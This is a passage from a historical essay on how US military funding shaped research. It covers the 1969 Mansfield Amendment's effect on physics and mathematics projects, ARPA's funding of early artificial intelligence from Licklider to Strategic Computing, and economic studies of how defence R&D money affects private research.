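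One year's money understates the loss, because the services usually paid for a project in instalments over many years. The 72 Air Force projects in the table had received nearly $19 million before 1970, and many would probably have continued for years. Even so, the total was tiny compared with the cut of at least $193 million that Mansfield's goal required.

### Physics and mathematics

The disqualified projects were concentrated in a few subjects. The Air Force disqualified 26 of its 27 nuclear physics projects, on which it had spent about $12 million over the years, and moved the last one to another programme. The Navy disqualified 29 of 52 projects in nuclear physics, 47 of 200 in general physics and 13 of 31 in astronomy. Nuclear and general physics made up about a tenth of the projects the Navy reviewed but more than a third of those it disqualified. In April 1970 ONR also decided to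 drop its programmes in fundamental physics and elementary particle physics.

The Army disqualified a larger share of its projects in mathematics than in any other field, 17 of about 120, which was more than three times its overall rate. GAO describes three of them, two on ideas from the nineteenth-century mathematician Bernhard Riemann and one on algebraic topology, which uses algebra to study shapes. The Army had supported them for 10 to 16 years, at roughly $20,000 a year each. It had relied mainly on the National Academy of Sciences' good opinion of the work and on the mathematicians' reputations. It had renewed one of the contracts eight times with no sign that anyone had considered what the Army needed.

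These files support the view that the military funded some research without directing it. They also show how little senior officials had known about the research. A deputy director in Foster's office told the auditors that the reviews had been useful because top managers had never before looked at the research in detail. For years programme officers had been free to support subjects they thought worthwhile, but they lost some of that freedom once their superiors began to read the files.

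When the services disqualified a project, they usually said either that the problem was not specifically military and was a civilian agency's responsibility, or that the research was too far from any application. The Air Force gave up work on a rabies vaccine for the first reason, since the National Institutes of Health had funded rabies research for over 30 years and was already supporting the same investigator. It also dropped a study of how whistling swans migrate over Chesapeake Bay. The researchers had hoped to help aircraft avoid the birds, but the Air Force thought the results would interest only naturalists. The Navy ended 14 years of research on preventing tooth decay through diet, partly because most sailors didn't serve long enough to benefit.

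### How reviewers judged relevance

Neither the Defense Secretary's office nor the heads of the services defined "direct and apparent". An official in Foster's office told the auditors that relevance was a matter of individual judgement and that nobody should set specific criteria for it. Each service therefore created its own procedure.

The chief scientist at the Army's research office in Durham, North Carolina, asked whether staff could explain a project's military use to a layman. He accepted research that was likely to improve equipment for a recognised military task, such as night vision or moving supplies. The Office of Naval Research gave its staff a list of nine functions, which included navigation and weaponry but also "energy conversion" and "Navy environment". Six officials then reviewed each project in turn, and each could overrule the one before. They could classify a project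 as one that did not comply as written but would if its title or statement of objectives were revised.

Reviewers often disagreed:

- The Durham office disqualified 28 projects that had 1970 money. Army headquarters reinstated 14 of them, saying that the office had been too strict.
- The first two Navy reviewers rejected only five of the 200 general physics projects. Their superiors raised the number to 47.
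- Air Force reviewers rejected 88 astronomy projects. The official in charge of the Air Force's laboratories reinstated 73 because he saw possible uses in communications and surveillance, which he thought the reviewers had missed because they worked in other fields.

The number of rejected projects across the Air Force rose from 82 to 95 and then to 202 in successive reviews, before the same official reversed about 42 percent of the rejections. A further review in April brought the total to 151. These swings are too large to come from careful readings of the same rule. Donald MacArthur, another of Foster's deputies, had predicted this, telling Physics Today that it was hard to connect a project to a specific military function in one step, but that he could do it in three. The Chief of Naval Research rejected physics projects that he thought were several steps from the Navy's needs. In nuclear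 physics, he wanted the Navy to work on controlling fusion on Earth rather than on how stars produce energy.

Officials of the armed services told the auditors that almost any project could pass as relevant "by use of the proper phrases". ARPA's relevance statements support this. Project managers and programme directors wrote them, sometimes with help from the contractors, and ARPA did not require the statements to name a specific military function. The largest project that GAO questioned was a $9.6 million effort at two universities to build computer tools for behavioural scientists. ARPA's statement listed many possible uses for the tools, such as finding out why a few American pilots in Korea shot down many aircraft while others shot down none, or helping to plan an airdrop of safe-conduct passes to enemy soldiers. The auditors thought the project probably belonged at NSF. They also thought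 the State Department would have been a better sponsor for two ARPA projects on forecasting international conflict. The Air Force, by contrast, had disqualified a study of violent social protest as the State Department's business.

ARPA's director gave another explanation for why none of his projects failed. He told a House committee that he and his deputy had reviewed the whole programme in late 1967 and early 1968 and turned it towards defence, so Section 203 repeated a test they were already using. If so, ARPA may already have dropped some of its least military work. But this doesn't explain why its behavioural projects passed when the services rejected similar ones.

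### Budget cuts and the clause

The Pentagon was cutting its research budget at the same time. Congress had reduced its money for basic and applied research by 13 to 15 percent in fiscal 1970, and MacArthur expected Section 203 to account for less than that. Physics Today's *DuBridge, McElroy, Daddario Comment on Budget Prospects* reports that the Pentagon was spending about $20 million less on university research in 1970 than in 1969. Lee DuBridge, President Nixon's science adviser, thought projects affected by the amendment might account for about $5 million of this, though he wasn't sure of the figure. He also thought that well over 90 percent of existing projects were allowable.

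These two causes are hard to separate, because officials used the clause to decide where to make the cuts. Grant Hansen, the Air Force's assistant secretary for research and development, said in a statement printed in Physics Today's *Confusion Mounts Over Section 203* that the Air Force used Section 203 mainly to choose which programmes to reduce. The projects that might fail the test were worth far less than the Air Force had to save anyway. It also applied the test to money left over from earlier years, which the law did not cover, because it wanted to follow the intent of Congress as well as the letter of the law.

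Without the clause, then, the Air Force would still have had to cut its research by a similar amount, but it might have spread the cuts more evenly. Even before the general cut, the Pentagon planned to reduce its spending on nuclear physics from $8.4 million in fiscal 1969 to $6.4 million in 1970, while slightly increasing its spending on other basic physics. Foster's office had also named high-energy physics as a field it had recently stopped supporting. Section 203 probably turned a gradual withdrawal from these subjects into a sudden one.

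### The looser wording of 1970

Section 203 applied only to money authorised for fiscal 1970, so Congress had to decide whether to renew it. The House Armed Services Committee warned in April 1970 that the clause was "fraught with danger" for research whose military value might not appear for five or ten years. The House dropped the clause from its bill for 1971, but the Senate kept it. According to Physics Today's *Prospects for physics support continue to deteriorate*, House negotiators objected that narrow readings of relevance were harming basic research.

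The two sides compromised in *Public Law 91-441*, which was enacted on 7 October 1970. A project now needed only "a potential relationship to a military function or operation", and the Defense Secretary decided whether it had one. The new clause covered all Pentagon research money, whichever law authorised it, but it was so loose that hardly any project could fail the test. Mansfield called it "a legislative act of abdication" and said he would rather have had no clause at all. Congress also made a non-binding declaration that NSF should provide a larger share of the government's support for basic research.

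The statutes show that the restriction on ARPA began in 1969, although some accounts date it to 1973. The law containing Section 203 authorised $450.2 million for the "Defense Agencies", which included ARPA, and Congress made no exception for them. In the following months, ARPA wrote relevance statements for all its active projects, and its director testified to Congress about the effect. A law passed in 1973 could only have repeated or tightened the restriction.

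### What NSF took over

Congress set up no procedure for moving projects from the Pentagon to civilian agencies. NSF's director, William McElroy, asked for an extra $10 million in fiscal 1971 to deal with new proposals. This was more than the $8.8 million in disqualified projects, but McElroy also expected applications from scientists who had lost money from NASA and the AEC. He told Physics Today that projects affected by the amendment would have to compete with all the other proposals without special treatment.

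The National Science Foundation received more applications before it received more money. Its *Annual Report 1970* (1971) says that demand for grants in mathematics, physics, astronomy and chemistry rose sharply during fiscal 1970, largely because other agencies had changed their priorities. The foundation's funds for these subjects stayed nearly constant, so it turned down more proposals. In the same year it took over most of the funding of the Arecibo radio observatory in Puerto Rico, which the Pentagon had built. But that fiscal year began more than four months before Congress passed Section 203, so the transfer may have had other causes.

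NSF's ordinary project grants hardly grew afterwards. According to the National Science Foundation's *Annual Report 1971* (1972), its mathematics grants were $12.70 million in 1969, $12.66 million in 1970 and $12.93 million in 1971. Its physics grants fell from $30.35 million to $28.18 million and then rose to $31.11 million, but about $1.4 million of the 1971 figure went to the National Magnet Laboratory, which had not appeared in the physics grants before. At the inflation rate DuBridge was assuming at the time, about 5 percent a year, both subjects received less from NSF in real terms in 1971 than in 1969.

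The average NSF mathematics grant also fell in those two years, from about $27,500 to about $24,200, as the number of grants rose from 462 to 535. If the three Army projects that GAO described were typical, the 17 that the Army dropped had together cost about $350,000 a year. NSF could have funded them, but only by giving other mathematicians less. McElroy acknowledged in the 1971 report that some of NSF's increase "merely compensated" for support that other agencies had been forced to drop. He did not say how much, and there seems to be no count of how many of the 434 projects found a new sponsor.

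The wider cuts mattered more to physicists than Section 203 did. Carl York, an official in the White House science office, said in November 1970 that NSF, the Pentagon, the AEC and NASA supplied 99 percent of federal money for physics in universities and colleges. Between 1969 and 1970, NSF's budget had risen by $16.2 million, while the other three together had cut $51.3 million. Section 203 did not apply to the AEC or NASA, so it can explain only a small part of the loss. The effect on jobs was severe because American universities were still producing new physicists quickly. William Koch, the director of the American Institute of Physics, calculated that funding had to grow by 8 or 9 percent a year above inflation just to pay them all.

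### Did military support for fundamental science end?

Popular accounts often give the amendment a much larger effect. An anonymous entry in The Portal Wiki says that ARPA had to end, transfer or find new military justifications for many of its basic research projects. *Resurgent Militarism in Academia*, published by the activist group Science for the People, says that for a time the amendment helped push military work out of universities or made its military purpose more obvious. Both are right that researchers and officials had to state a military purpose more openly. Some scientists worried that they would have to defend work they had always described as pure to protesting students.

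The clause did not end military support for fundamental science. More than 93 percent of the projects passed, and the strict test applied to only one year's funding. ARPA, the agency most often named in accounts that say it did, disqualified no projects. Support came close to ending only for certain subjects in certain services, such as nuclear physics in the Air Force and particle physics in the Navy.

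The audit covered only existing projects, so it could have missed the effect on work that never started. A physicist who expected a rejection might not have applied, and a programme officer might have avoided anything that was hard to explain to a senator. Some of this caution predated the clause. When the Air Force stopped supporting a study of social attitudes in six developing countries, it told the researchers that it now had to guarantee that a study would "not invite attack from Congress, the press or the general public". That project ended before the Section 203 review began. A House committee had also given programme officers reason to be careful in 1968, when it complained about military studies with little apparent use.

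The new paperwork remained after Congress relaxed the strict wording. GAO reported that Air Force rules still required a "direct and coherent relationship" to an Air Force function, although Congress now required only a potential one. Staff also had to consider whether another agency would be a better sponsor and record their reasoning. GAO recommended that the Pentagon check whether the other services and defence agencies needed similar rules. Programme officers could still support fundamental research, but they now had to justify it in writing, in records that their superiors and Congress's auditors could read.

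## Did military money set the direction of early AI research?

By 1970, when the Section 203 review ended none of its projects, ARPA had been the main funder of artificial intelligence (AI) research for several years. Military influence is harder to test for in AI than in physics, because physicists had a discipline and plans for it before the armed services began to fund them. AI got its name only in 1955, and within a few years nearly everyone in the field depended on defence agencies. The best baseline is the short period before ARPA began to fund computing in 1962.

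### Who paid before 1962

The name "artificial intelligence" comes from a 1955 application for private money. John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth College, asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer meeting on machine intelligence. He applied with Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Marvin Minsky, a recent Princeton PhD in mathematics. They wanted to work from the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the foundation's officers had doubts but gave $7,500, mainly for the academics' summer salaries and expenses. Companies paid for their own staff.

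Military money was already supporting similar work elsewhere. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon came to the Dartmouth meeting in 1956 with the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in mathematical logic. They had met at the RAND Corporation, a non-profit research organisation set up by the Air Force. Through RAND, the Air Force paid for nearly all of the work, including the computer and the time of Clifford Shaw, the programmer who fitted the program into the computer's small memory. But the work addressed a question about human decisions that Simon had brought with him. He taught at a new business school at the Carnegie Institute of Technology (later Carnegie Mellon University), funded by the Ford Foundation, the Air Force and ONR. The school wanted to make the study of management mathematical, and Newell later stressed that his work with Simon was part of that plan.

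At MIT, McCarthy and Minsky started an AI project in September 1957 on the basis of a conversation with Jerome Wiesner, who ran a military-funded electronics laboratory. He gave them a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine. In return, they agreed to supervise some of the laboratory's mathematics students.

Meanwhile, the Navy paid for the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed at Cornell. A perceptron is a network of simulated neurons that learns from examples. Each time it puts an example in the wrong category, it changes the strength of the connections between neurons, and over time it makes fewer mistakes. Newell and Simon worked in the rival tradition, symbolic AI, in which programmers write facts and rules as symbols and the computer reasons by applying the rules.

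AI researchers had few sources of money outside the military. IBM had encouraged the earliest work, but an internal report from about 1960 argued strongly against broad support for AI. NSF helped universities buy computers but made few grants for research on computing itself.

### Licklider's office

In 1962 ARPA set up the Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO) under J. C. R. Licklider. Licklider, a psychologist, had studied how people work with machines, at Harvard during the war and later on air-defence projects at MIT. In a 1960 article he had predicted that people and computers would form partnerships able to think as no human brain ever had.

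*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) describes how his office worked. The office had a director, a few programme managers and very little other staff, and it could approve a proposal in weeks or even days. It put most of its money into a few universities, eventually eight, that it called centres of excellence. At least three of them received generous contracts at three-year intervals. ARPA did not hold formal competitions for this money or require the centres to deliver anything specific.

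MIT's Project MAC was the largest early example. Licklider helped Robert Fano, a former MIT colleague, develop the proposal. He then apparently reviewed it alone and sent it to ARPA's director, Jack Ruina, for approval. The project mainly developed time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once, but about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget, roughly $770,000, went to AI, with few specific objectives. This was about a hundred times the Rockefeller grant. Licklider left ARPA in 1964 and later returned to MIT to direct Project MAC.

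Today this would look like a serious conflict of interest, but Roland and Shiman found that even computer scientists outside the favoured group seldom complained. Most thought the agenda was reasonable and the results were good. The people inside the group had almost complete freedom. Newell recalled of the 1960s, "Once we got the money, we did what we thought was right with it."

IPTO funded far fewer places than ONR had. MIT, Carnegie, Stanford and the nearby Stanford Research Institute (SRI) received the most, and at least nine other universities received less. Thomas Haigh's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, in Communications of the ACM, repeats an estimate that ARPA spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined.

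This concentration mattered more because computers were scarce. Powerful machines were so large and expensive that only a few universities could have one for research. AI researchers also judged each other's ideas by whether they led to a working program, so someone without regular access to a good computer could contribute little. In 1965 IPTO increased its funding for McCarthy's new laboratory at Stanford, which used the money to improve its computers and start five large projects. Much like an oceanographer without a place on a Navy-funded ship, a researcher at a poorer university could have a good idea and a small grant but no means to test the idea.

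Roland and Shiman report that critics of the system also say it favoured conventional ideas. The centres attracted the best students, and their staff had an advantage in getting fellowships and journal space. IPTO usually hired its officials from among the researchers it funded, so people with a different view seldom got to decide what the field should work on.

### Did military purposes shape the field's ideas?

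Paul Edwards, a historian of computing, argues in *The Closed World* (1996) that military money did set the direction of early AI research. In his account, Cold War planners imagined the whole world as one technical system that they could watch and control. They saw people as parts of this system, with minds that processed information for it. Edwards thinks ARPA drew AI into a hopeless attempt to protect the United States with "an impenetrable bubble of high technology", and that military command and control shaped Licklider's vision of computing.

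Licklider gave him some support in 1964 by saying that AI was central to ARPA's mission because it was a key to better command-and-control systems. But an official asking the Pentagon for money would have said this whatever his motives. Roland and Shiman believe that Licklider sincerely expected military uses to follow, although his enthusiasm for joining people to computers went well beyond any military task.

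Johnnie Penn's Cambridge thesis, *Inventing Intelligence*, looks for military influence in an earlier period, from about 1952 to 1961. Penn relates the careers of Simon, Rosenblatt, McCarthy and Minsky to the priorities of the American military and industry, and argues that the usual story of AI's origins hides this background. But the thesis traces their ideas to different sources. Simon borrowed from management science and operations research, Rosenblatt from statistics and the economics of Friedrich Hayek, McCarthy from programming and teaching, and Minsky from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and animals. Operations research and cybernetics both owed much to wartime military work, but Hayek's economics did not. Penn's evidence therefore suggests a general culture of modelling and managing human behaviour with mathematics more than it suggests that the armed services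 chose the field's questions.

Yarden Katz's *Artificial Whiteness* (2020) goes furthest. According to Haigh, it treats the changes from one AI technique to another as distractions from the field's constant service to militarism, American imperialism and capitalism. This is mostly a claim about whom AI served, and hard to test as a claim about the research agenda. If every technique served the same interests, those interests can't explain why researchers preferred one technique to another. An extract from the book does provide useful counterexamples, describing AI practitioners who challenged the field's "militarized agenda" and even the concept of AI.

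Haigh is inclined to see the founders instead as "brilliant boondogglers" who diverted a little Cold War money to their own obsessions. AI cost very little compared with the SAGE air-defence network or missile guidance. McCarthy, who had a communist upbringing, visited the Soviet Union five times in the 1960s. Minsky claimed that Defense Department money did less intellectual damage than money from the Commerce or Education departments would have. These details make it unlikely that the founders saw themselves as serving the Pentagon. The Pentagon may still have influenced them, since the physicists Forman studied also felt free.

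The best-known sentence in this dispute is by Philip Agre, who took his doctorate at MIT's AI laboratory in 1988. In *Toward a Critical Technical Practice* (1997), he wrote that if AI had been a servant of the military "then it enjoyed a wildly indulgent master". He was partly describing his own five years as a fellow of the Hertz Foundation, which existed to support military research and relied largely on scientists from the Livermore weapons laboratory to run the programme. Fellows had to listen to lunchtime speeches by the physicist Edward Teller, but the foundation knowingly supported several students who opposed militarism. While the foundation and later ARPA were paying him, Agre read a great deal of philosophy and literary theory, which helped him become a critic of his own field.

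In context, the sentence is weaker evidence for independence than it looks. Agre denies that AI's founders shaped their work to suit military funders, but he also denies that the field was intellectually autonomous. He thinks ARPA left the laboratories alone for more than twenty years because their research already fit the military's view of the world so well. Broad topics such as planning, vision and problem-solving suited both sides because researchers could pursue them as they liked, and officials could easily explain to their superiors why the Pentagon needed the work.

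An essay in Boston Review (2024) asks why so few subversive or radical innovations came out of AI if researchers really had so much autonomy. Agre's account suggests this was because IPTO gave freedom to people who already shared its outlook. But judging the effect of military money requires a comparison with civilian funding. Scientists with civilian funding don't often produce subversive work either, and no American civilian agency supported AI on anything like ARPA's scale.

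### Why did symbolic AI win?

Symbolic methods dominated AI from the 1960s to the 1980s, while neural networks such as the perceptron became marginal. The armed services did not simply prefer one to the other, since ONR supported both Rosenblatt, who developed the perceptron, and Minsky, who favoured symbolic methods. The Air Force also supported Minsky, along with Newell and Simon.

The timing also counts against the simple explanation that funding set the direction of early AI research. Minsky wrote his 1954 dissertation on neural networks but changed direction before IPTO existed. In his thesis, Penn credits Minsky's 1961 paper, "Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence", with setting AI's agenda for the next two decades. Licklider's broad list of subjects worth funding included pattern recognition, the kind of task that perceptrons performed.

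IPTO probably influenced the field more by backing a few trusted people than through any opinion about methods. Minsky, McCarthy, Newell and Simon led the three main university laboratories, and all four preferred the symbolic approach. ARPA gave their laboratories better computers and many more graduate students. That support could turn the symbolic approach's modest lead in 1961 into dominance a decade later, even if no one at ARPA disliked neural networks. The laboratories' influence was still obvious in 1977, when Simon, Minsky, McCarthy and researchers trained in Simon's line gave six of the nine invited papers at the field's main international conference. Kaiser found something similar in physics classrooms, where a patron also changed what a field studied without having a view on what it should study.

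Technical reasons also mattered. Agre points out that the successful methods used the flexibility of the digital computer, and large neural networks would have needed far more computing power than anyone had. In 1969 Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, which proved strict limits on what simple networks could do. ARPA funded their laboratory, but other mathematicians could check the proofs.

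Civilian funders also chose symbolic methods. NASA provided part of the initial funding for DENDRAL, a program begun at Stanford in 1965 that used chemists' rules to work out the structure of molecules. When Japan's industry ministry planned a national AI project in the late 1970s, it drew loosely on programs of this kind. Its planners consulted American AI researchers, so Japan's choice is not independent evidence. Still, symbolic AI evidently appealed to funders without military aims.

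Military money therefore seems to explain how decisively symbolic AI beat neural networks better than it explains why symbolic AI won. The best evidence that the money decided the winner would be proposals from neural-network researchers that IPTO rejected, or results from a neural-network laboratory with Project MAC's budget, but nobody funded such a laboratory.

### Machine translation and the Lighthill report

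Reliance on a few funders also meant that a single bad review could do great damage to a field. Machine translation was one of the first language problems to attract military money. The Defense Department, the CIA and the civilian NSF jointly sponsored a scientific panel, ALPAC, to examine its progress. After the panel's damning report in 1966, American funding for the subject dried up.

In Britain, a civilian agency treated AI at least as harshly. The Science Research Council asked Sir James Lighthill, an eminent applied mathematician at Cambridge, to review the field. By Haigh's account, it did so specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the country's most important AI centre. In his 1973 report, Lighthill supported practical industrial automation and the use of computers to study the brain, but opposed funding ambitious work that tried to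 combine the two in a general science of machine intelligence.

Scholars disagree about the Lighthill report's effect in the United States. According to the National Research Council, it led the Defense Department to set up a panel that included some prominent AI researchers and raised some of the same questions about ARPA's programme. ARPA then moved money out of robotics, which hurt SRI in particular. Saul Amarel, who later ran IPTO, said the report "didn't affect this country". He may be nearly right, since ARPA had its own reasons for wanting more practical results.

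### Heilmeier's questions

The change began before the Lighthill report. Lawrence Roberts, who became IPTO's director in 1969, gave AI a formal programme with its own budget line, which officials then had to justify to the Pentagon and Congress. He recalled that after Section 203 his staff described AI to Congress in terms of its possible impact instead of its theory. In 1972 ARPA added "Defense" to its name and became DARPA.

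George Heilmeier, a former RCA electrical engineer, became DARPA's director in 1975. He mocked the agency as "NSF West" and wanted every project to serve the Defense Department. He asked what was new about a proposal, how he could measure its success, and what milestones would show progress. By his own account, a group of AI researchers came to tell him that his job was to give money to good people without asking questions. He thought this irresponsible and said they wanted "a cashier's booth set up in the Pentagon".

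Heilmeier supported AI research that he could connect to a practical use. He promoted a simulated Navy command centre and special computers for running LISP, the programming language that McCarthy had invented for AI. He cut other work, and basic research fell from about 60 percent of IPTO's total budget at the start of the 1970s to 42 percent by fiscal 1980. His questions would seem ordinary to most applicants for public money, but they shocked laboratories that had been able to decide what to do after the money arrived.

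Even so, fundamental work continued. *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (Fikes and Garvey, 2020) includes a memoir by David Israel, a philosophy professor who had never taken a computer-science course. In 1978, the year after Heilmeier left, the contractor Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN) asked him to work out a precise theory of meaning for a language that AI programs could use to store knowledge. DARPA funded the project, and Israel calls its continued support "absolutely essential" to basic research of this kind.

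### Speech understanding

ARPA's speech programme shows how the new emphasis on results could affect a line of research. In 1971 Roberts decided to fund computer systems that could understand continuous speech, against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. He hoped for a system that could understand a vocabulary of 10,000 words from any speaker. His advisers, who included Newell and Licklider, recommended 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to pay for five more.

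A Carnegie system called HARPY came closest to the target in 1976 and may have exceeded it. But DARPA and the researchers had not agreed in advance on exactly how to test the systems, so they argued over whether the programme had succeeded. DARPA did not continue it for the second five years. Licklider thought the research had met its main objectives but had not produced a sufficiently impressive device.

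The programme also provides evidence that most of the research teams preferred symbolic methods. They tried to give their systems knowledge of English grammar and of what a speaker was likely to mean. James Baker, a graduate student at Carnegie, instead built a statistical system called DRAGON. It used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a series of unseen states that produce sounds with certain probabilities. The computer looks for the series most likely to have produced the sounds it received. DRAGON soon began to outperform rival systems, and HARPY built on it.

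Baker's statistical approach differed from the prevailing approach to AI at Carnegie, but military money had supported it too. Some historians credit two mathematicians at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, with introducing the models he used, and Baker developed DRAGON within ARPA's own programme. The preference for rules over statistics came mainly from the AI laboratories. After DARPA withdrew, IBM continued large-scale work on the statistical methods, which became the basis of commercial products in the 1990s. Speech recognition could survive a military cut because, unlike most other parts of AI, it had the support of a rich company.

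### Was there an AI winter in the 1970s?

Popular histories often describe the years from 1974 to 1980 as the first "AI winter", a period when money and confidence disappeared. Colin Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, supports this account and blames the researchers' own promises. In 1958 Simon and Newell had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. By about 1970 this had not happened, and ARPA began to cut its support. Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's who ran AI projects at Stanford, called the change "the end of Eden". The roboticist Hans Moravec remembered that researchers felt unable to promise less in a new proposal than in the last one, so they promised more. He said some groups' contracts, worth $2 million a year, were "cut to almost nothing".

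Haigh replies that the field as a whole was growing. He counted members of SIGART, the AI special interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, when Lighthill's report appeared, and about 3,500 by mid-1978. Its membership grew by an average of about 23 percent a year over that period, compared with about 19 percent over the previous four years. The ACM itself grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became more common in books during the 1970s, after a pause in the mid-1960s, a period most histories call a golden age.

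These figures are good evidence against a general collapse of interest, but much weaker evidence about funding, because joining SIGART cost little and did not require a research post. The group's bulletin later described many of those involved in AI as people in other fields who thought it might be relevant to them. Membership could therefore triple without any increase in the number of funded research projects.

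Sources differ on how much DARPA cut AI funding. The National Research Council says that the agency's money for Carnegie, MIT and Stanford did not "even diminish much", although DARPA demanded more reports and results. This is hard to reconcile with Moravec's recollection unless the worst cuts fell on particular projects, such as speech and SRI's robots. Roland and Shiman report that IPTO's budget stayed flat under Heilmeier, during a period of rapid inflation. DARPA's total budget fell steadily in real terms from 1970 to 1976.

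The two accounts are compatible if the cuts hit a few famous laboratories while AI spread to many other universities. Haigh suggests this himself, and adds that people from the famous laboratories were the most likely to write memoirs. "Winter" is a reasonable name for what happened to speech research at DARPA's contractors or to robotics at SRI, but a poor one for American AI in general. By the late 1970s the field no longer needed growing military budgets to attract people, though its leading laboratories still depended on them.

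### Strategic Computing

DARPA returned to AI on a much larger scale in 1983 with Strategic Computing, a ten-year programme that cost more than $1 billion. The agency commissioned Roland and Shiman's history of the programme. Duke University, where the two historians worked, wanted them to promise only their best effort, but DARPA's contracting agents wanted an "acceptable manuscript", and the second contract required approval before publication. A new DARPA official then withdrew support, arguing that a favourable history would look like a whitewash and that the agency's enemies would use an unfavourable one. Roland finished the book without the agency's money. He and Shiman never got full access to DARPA's records, although they did not think anyone was hiding a scandal.

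Strategic Computing began as an attempt to restore research money. Robert Kahn became IPTO's director in 1979 on condition that its budget would grow, and he wanted much more basic research on chips, computer design and AI. He expected military uses to follow from better technology. Robert Cooper, who became DARPA's director in 1981, preferred to choose military applications that would create demand for the research. Congress wanted definite objectives and milestones before it would fund the program, and Cooper thought the May 1983 plan included too little about military uses. His staff had rewritten it by October (Salisbury 2020, *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI*).

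The Army would get a vehicle that drove itself, the Air Force a computer assistant for pilots, and the Navy a system for managing battles. DARPA tied each part of its AI research to at least one of these projects. Computer vision researchers worked on the vehicle, for example, and natural language researchers on battle management. This affected the agenda more directly than anything Licklider had done, because it gave researchers a particular problem as well as a subject.

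Researchers had also helped create demand for the programme. Japan's industry ministry announced its "Fifth Generation" computer project in October 1981. Feigenbaum praised it in Tokyo, then toured American computer science departments to warn them about it. In 1983 he and the writer Pamela McCorduck published a book that called for a large American response for the sake of national defence. Feigenbaum later said the book "definitely helped sell" Strategic Computing. Garvey thinks the threat was mostly imaginary, since the Japanese project concentrated on basic research and had no plans for commercial products. Kahn had been trying to enlarge IPTO's budget since 1979, so the Japanese project probably helped him but was not his original reason for seeking more money.

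Federal spending on AI, including Strategic Computing, grew quickly:

| | 1984 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research | $44.1 million | $86 million |
| Pentagon's share of basic research | 73% | 59% |
| Applied research | $61.5 million | $188 million |
| Pentagon's share of applied research | 92% | 95% |

According to these National Research Council figures, funding for basic research nearly doubled in four years despite the turn to applications, and civilian agencies provided a growing share of it. But funding for applied research tripled, and about 60 percent of Strategic Computing's money went to industry. Of the 30 main contractors for software and AI, more than 20 were established defence companies. A student entering the field in 1988 would have found many more jobs than in 1980, and a larger share of them would have been in work designed for a military customer.

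The programme did best in speech and language. DARPA began testing speech systems every year on tasks it had agreed with the researchers in advance, which avoided a repeat of the 1976 quarrel. University and company groups from around the world took part, and all quickly adopted whatever worked best. The National Research Council notes that the tests may also have narrowed the range of approaches people were willing to try.

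Other parts of the programme disappointed DARPA. The programme's researchers could build expert systems for narrow subjects, using rules taken from human specialists. But they never produced the general version meant to serve all the applications. A vision system designed for driving did not transfer to factory work. Amarel, who took over IPTO in 1985, had doubted from the start that such general systems were feasible, and concentrated on specific military uses. Congress cut the Pentagon's research budget the same year. A plan for the programme's second phase reclassified machine intelligence as software, and by 1990 the original AI goals had disappeared.

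Haigh dates the real AI winter to the late 1980s, when the market for expert systems collapsed. In a later column in Communications of the ACM, he argues that AI then became more pluralistic, as researchers lost faith in its dominant approaches. Neural networks, which had begun to revive in the mid-1980s, were among the methods that benefited. We would expect this if concentrated funding had helped keep rival methods out. But expert systems had also disappointed their commercial customers, which would have damaged symbolic AI no matter who had funded the research.

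## How large is the effect of defence funding when it is measured?

Letters, contracts and memoirs record what scientists did with military money, but nobody could observe what they would have done without it. This is partly why Forman and Kevles, who agreed on many of the facts about American physics, disagreed about what those facts meant.

Economists try to estimate what would have happened without the funding by comparing funded people, companies or places with similar ones that got less money or none. This is difficult because agencies choose whom they fund. If the Navy supports scientists who already study underwater sound, those scientists will publish more on it than their colleagues do, even if the money changed nothing. A convincing study therefore needs a group that got more money for reasons unrelated to what it would have done anyway.

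Most of these studies measure output, such as the number of patents or the amount of private research that follows public money. Fewer measure whether people changed what they worked on. Economists have also paid little attention to procurement contracts with companies, which accounted for most of the money at the height of the Cold War. *Has Corporate Science Really Declined* (Knott, 2025) counts 56 works on these contracts in one database of economics papers, compared with 558 on federal research grants to universities. In 1960, companies received 70 percent of federal research and development money and universities received 5.7 percent.

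### Defence money and private research

Governments may put research money into industries that are about to grow anyway, which would make the money look more effective than it is. *The Intellectual Spoils of War* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) avoids this problem by using changes in predicted defence research spending. These depend largely on wars and politics, so they should have little to do with an industry's commercial prospects. The data cover industries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and individual companies in France.

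In a 2019 version of the paper, Moretti and colleagues estimate that a 10 percent increase in government-funded research leads companies to increase their own research spending by 5 to 6 percent. Private research in the same industry also rises in other countries. The effect in dollars depends on how much companies already spend relative to the government. If a government spends $100 million on research in an industry where companies spend $400 million, another $10 million from the government would bring in $20 to $24 million from the companies. If the companies were spending only $50 million, it would bring in $2.5 to $3 million.

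This estimate measures the volume of research and doesn't show which problems the companies worked on. It suggests that defence money can shift the balance between industries by more than its own amount, because companies add to it. But companies may spend some of that extra money in the hope of winning weapons orders, since an industry that gets more defence research money can often expect more orders too. *Guaranteed Markets and Corporate Scientific Research* (Belenzon and Cioaca, 2021) argues that companies do scientific research to improve their chances of winning lucrative government procurement contracts. Universities have no weapons orders to win, so the estimate probably tells us little about them.

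### Open and specified topics

The US Air Force has run something close to an experiment on how tightly a military funder should define research. Through its small-business programme, it traditionally told companies what technology to develop. One call, quoted in Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement*, was to "Develop Capability to Measure the Health of High Impedance Resistive Materials". In 2018 the Air Force also began holding open competitions, in which companies could propose any technology they thought it might use.

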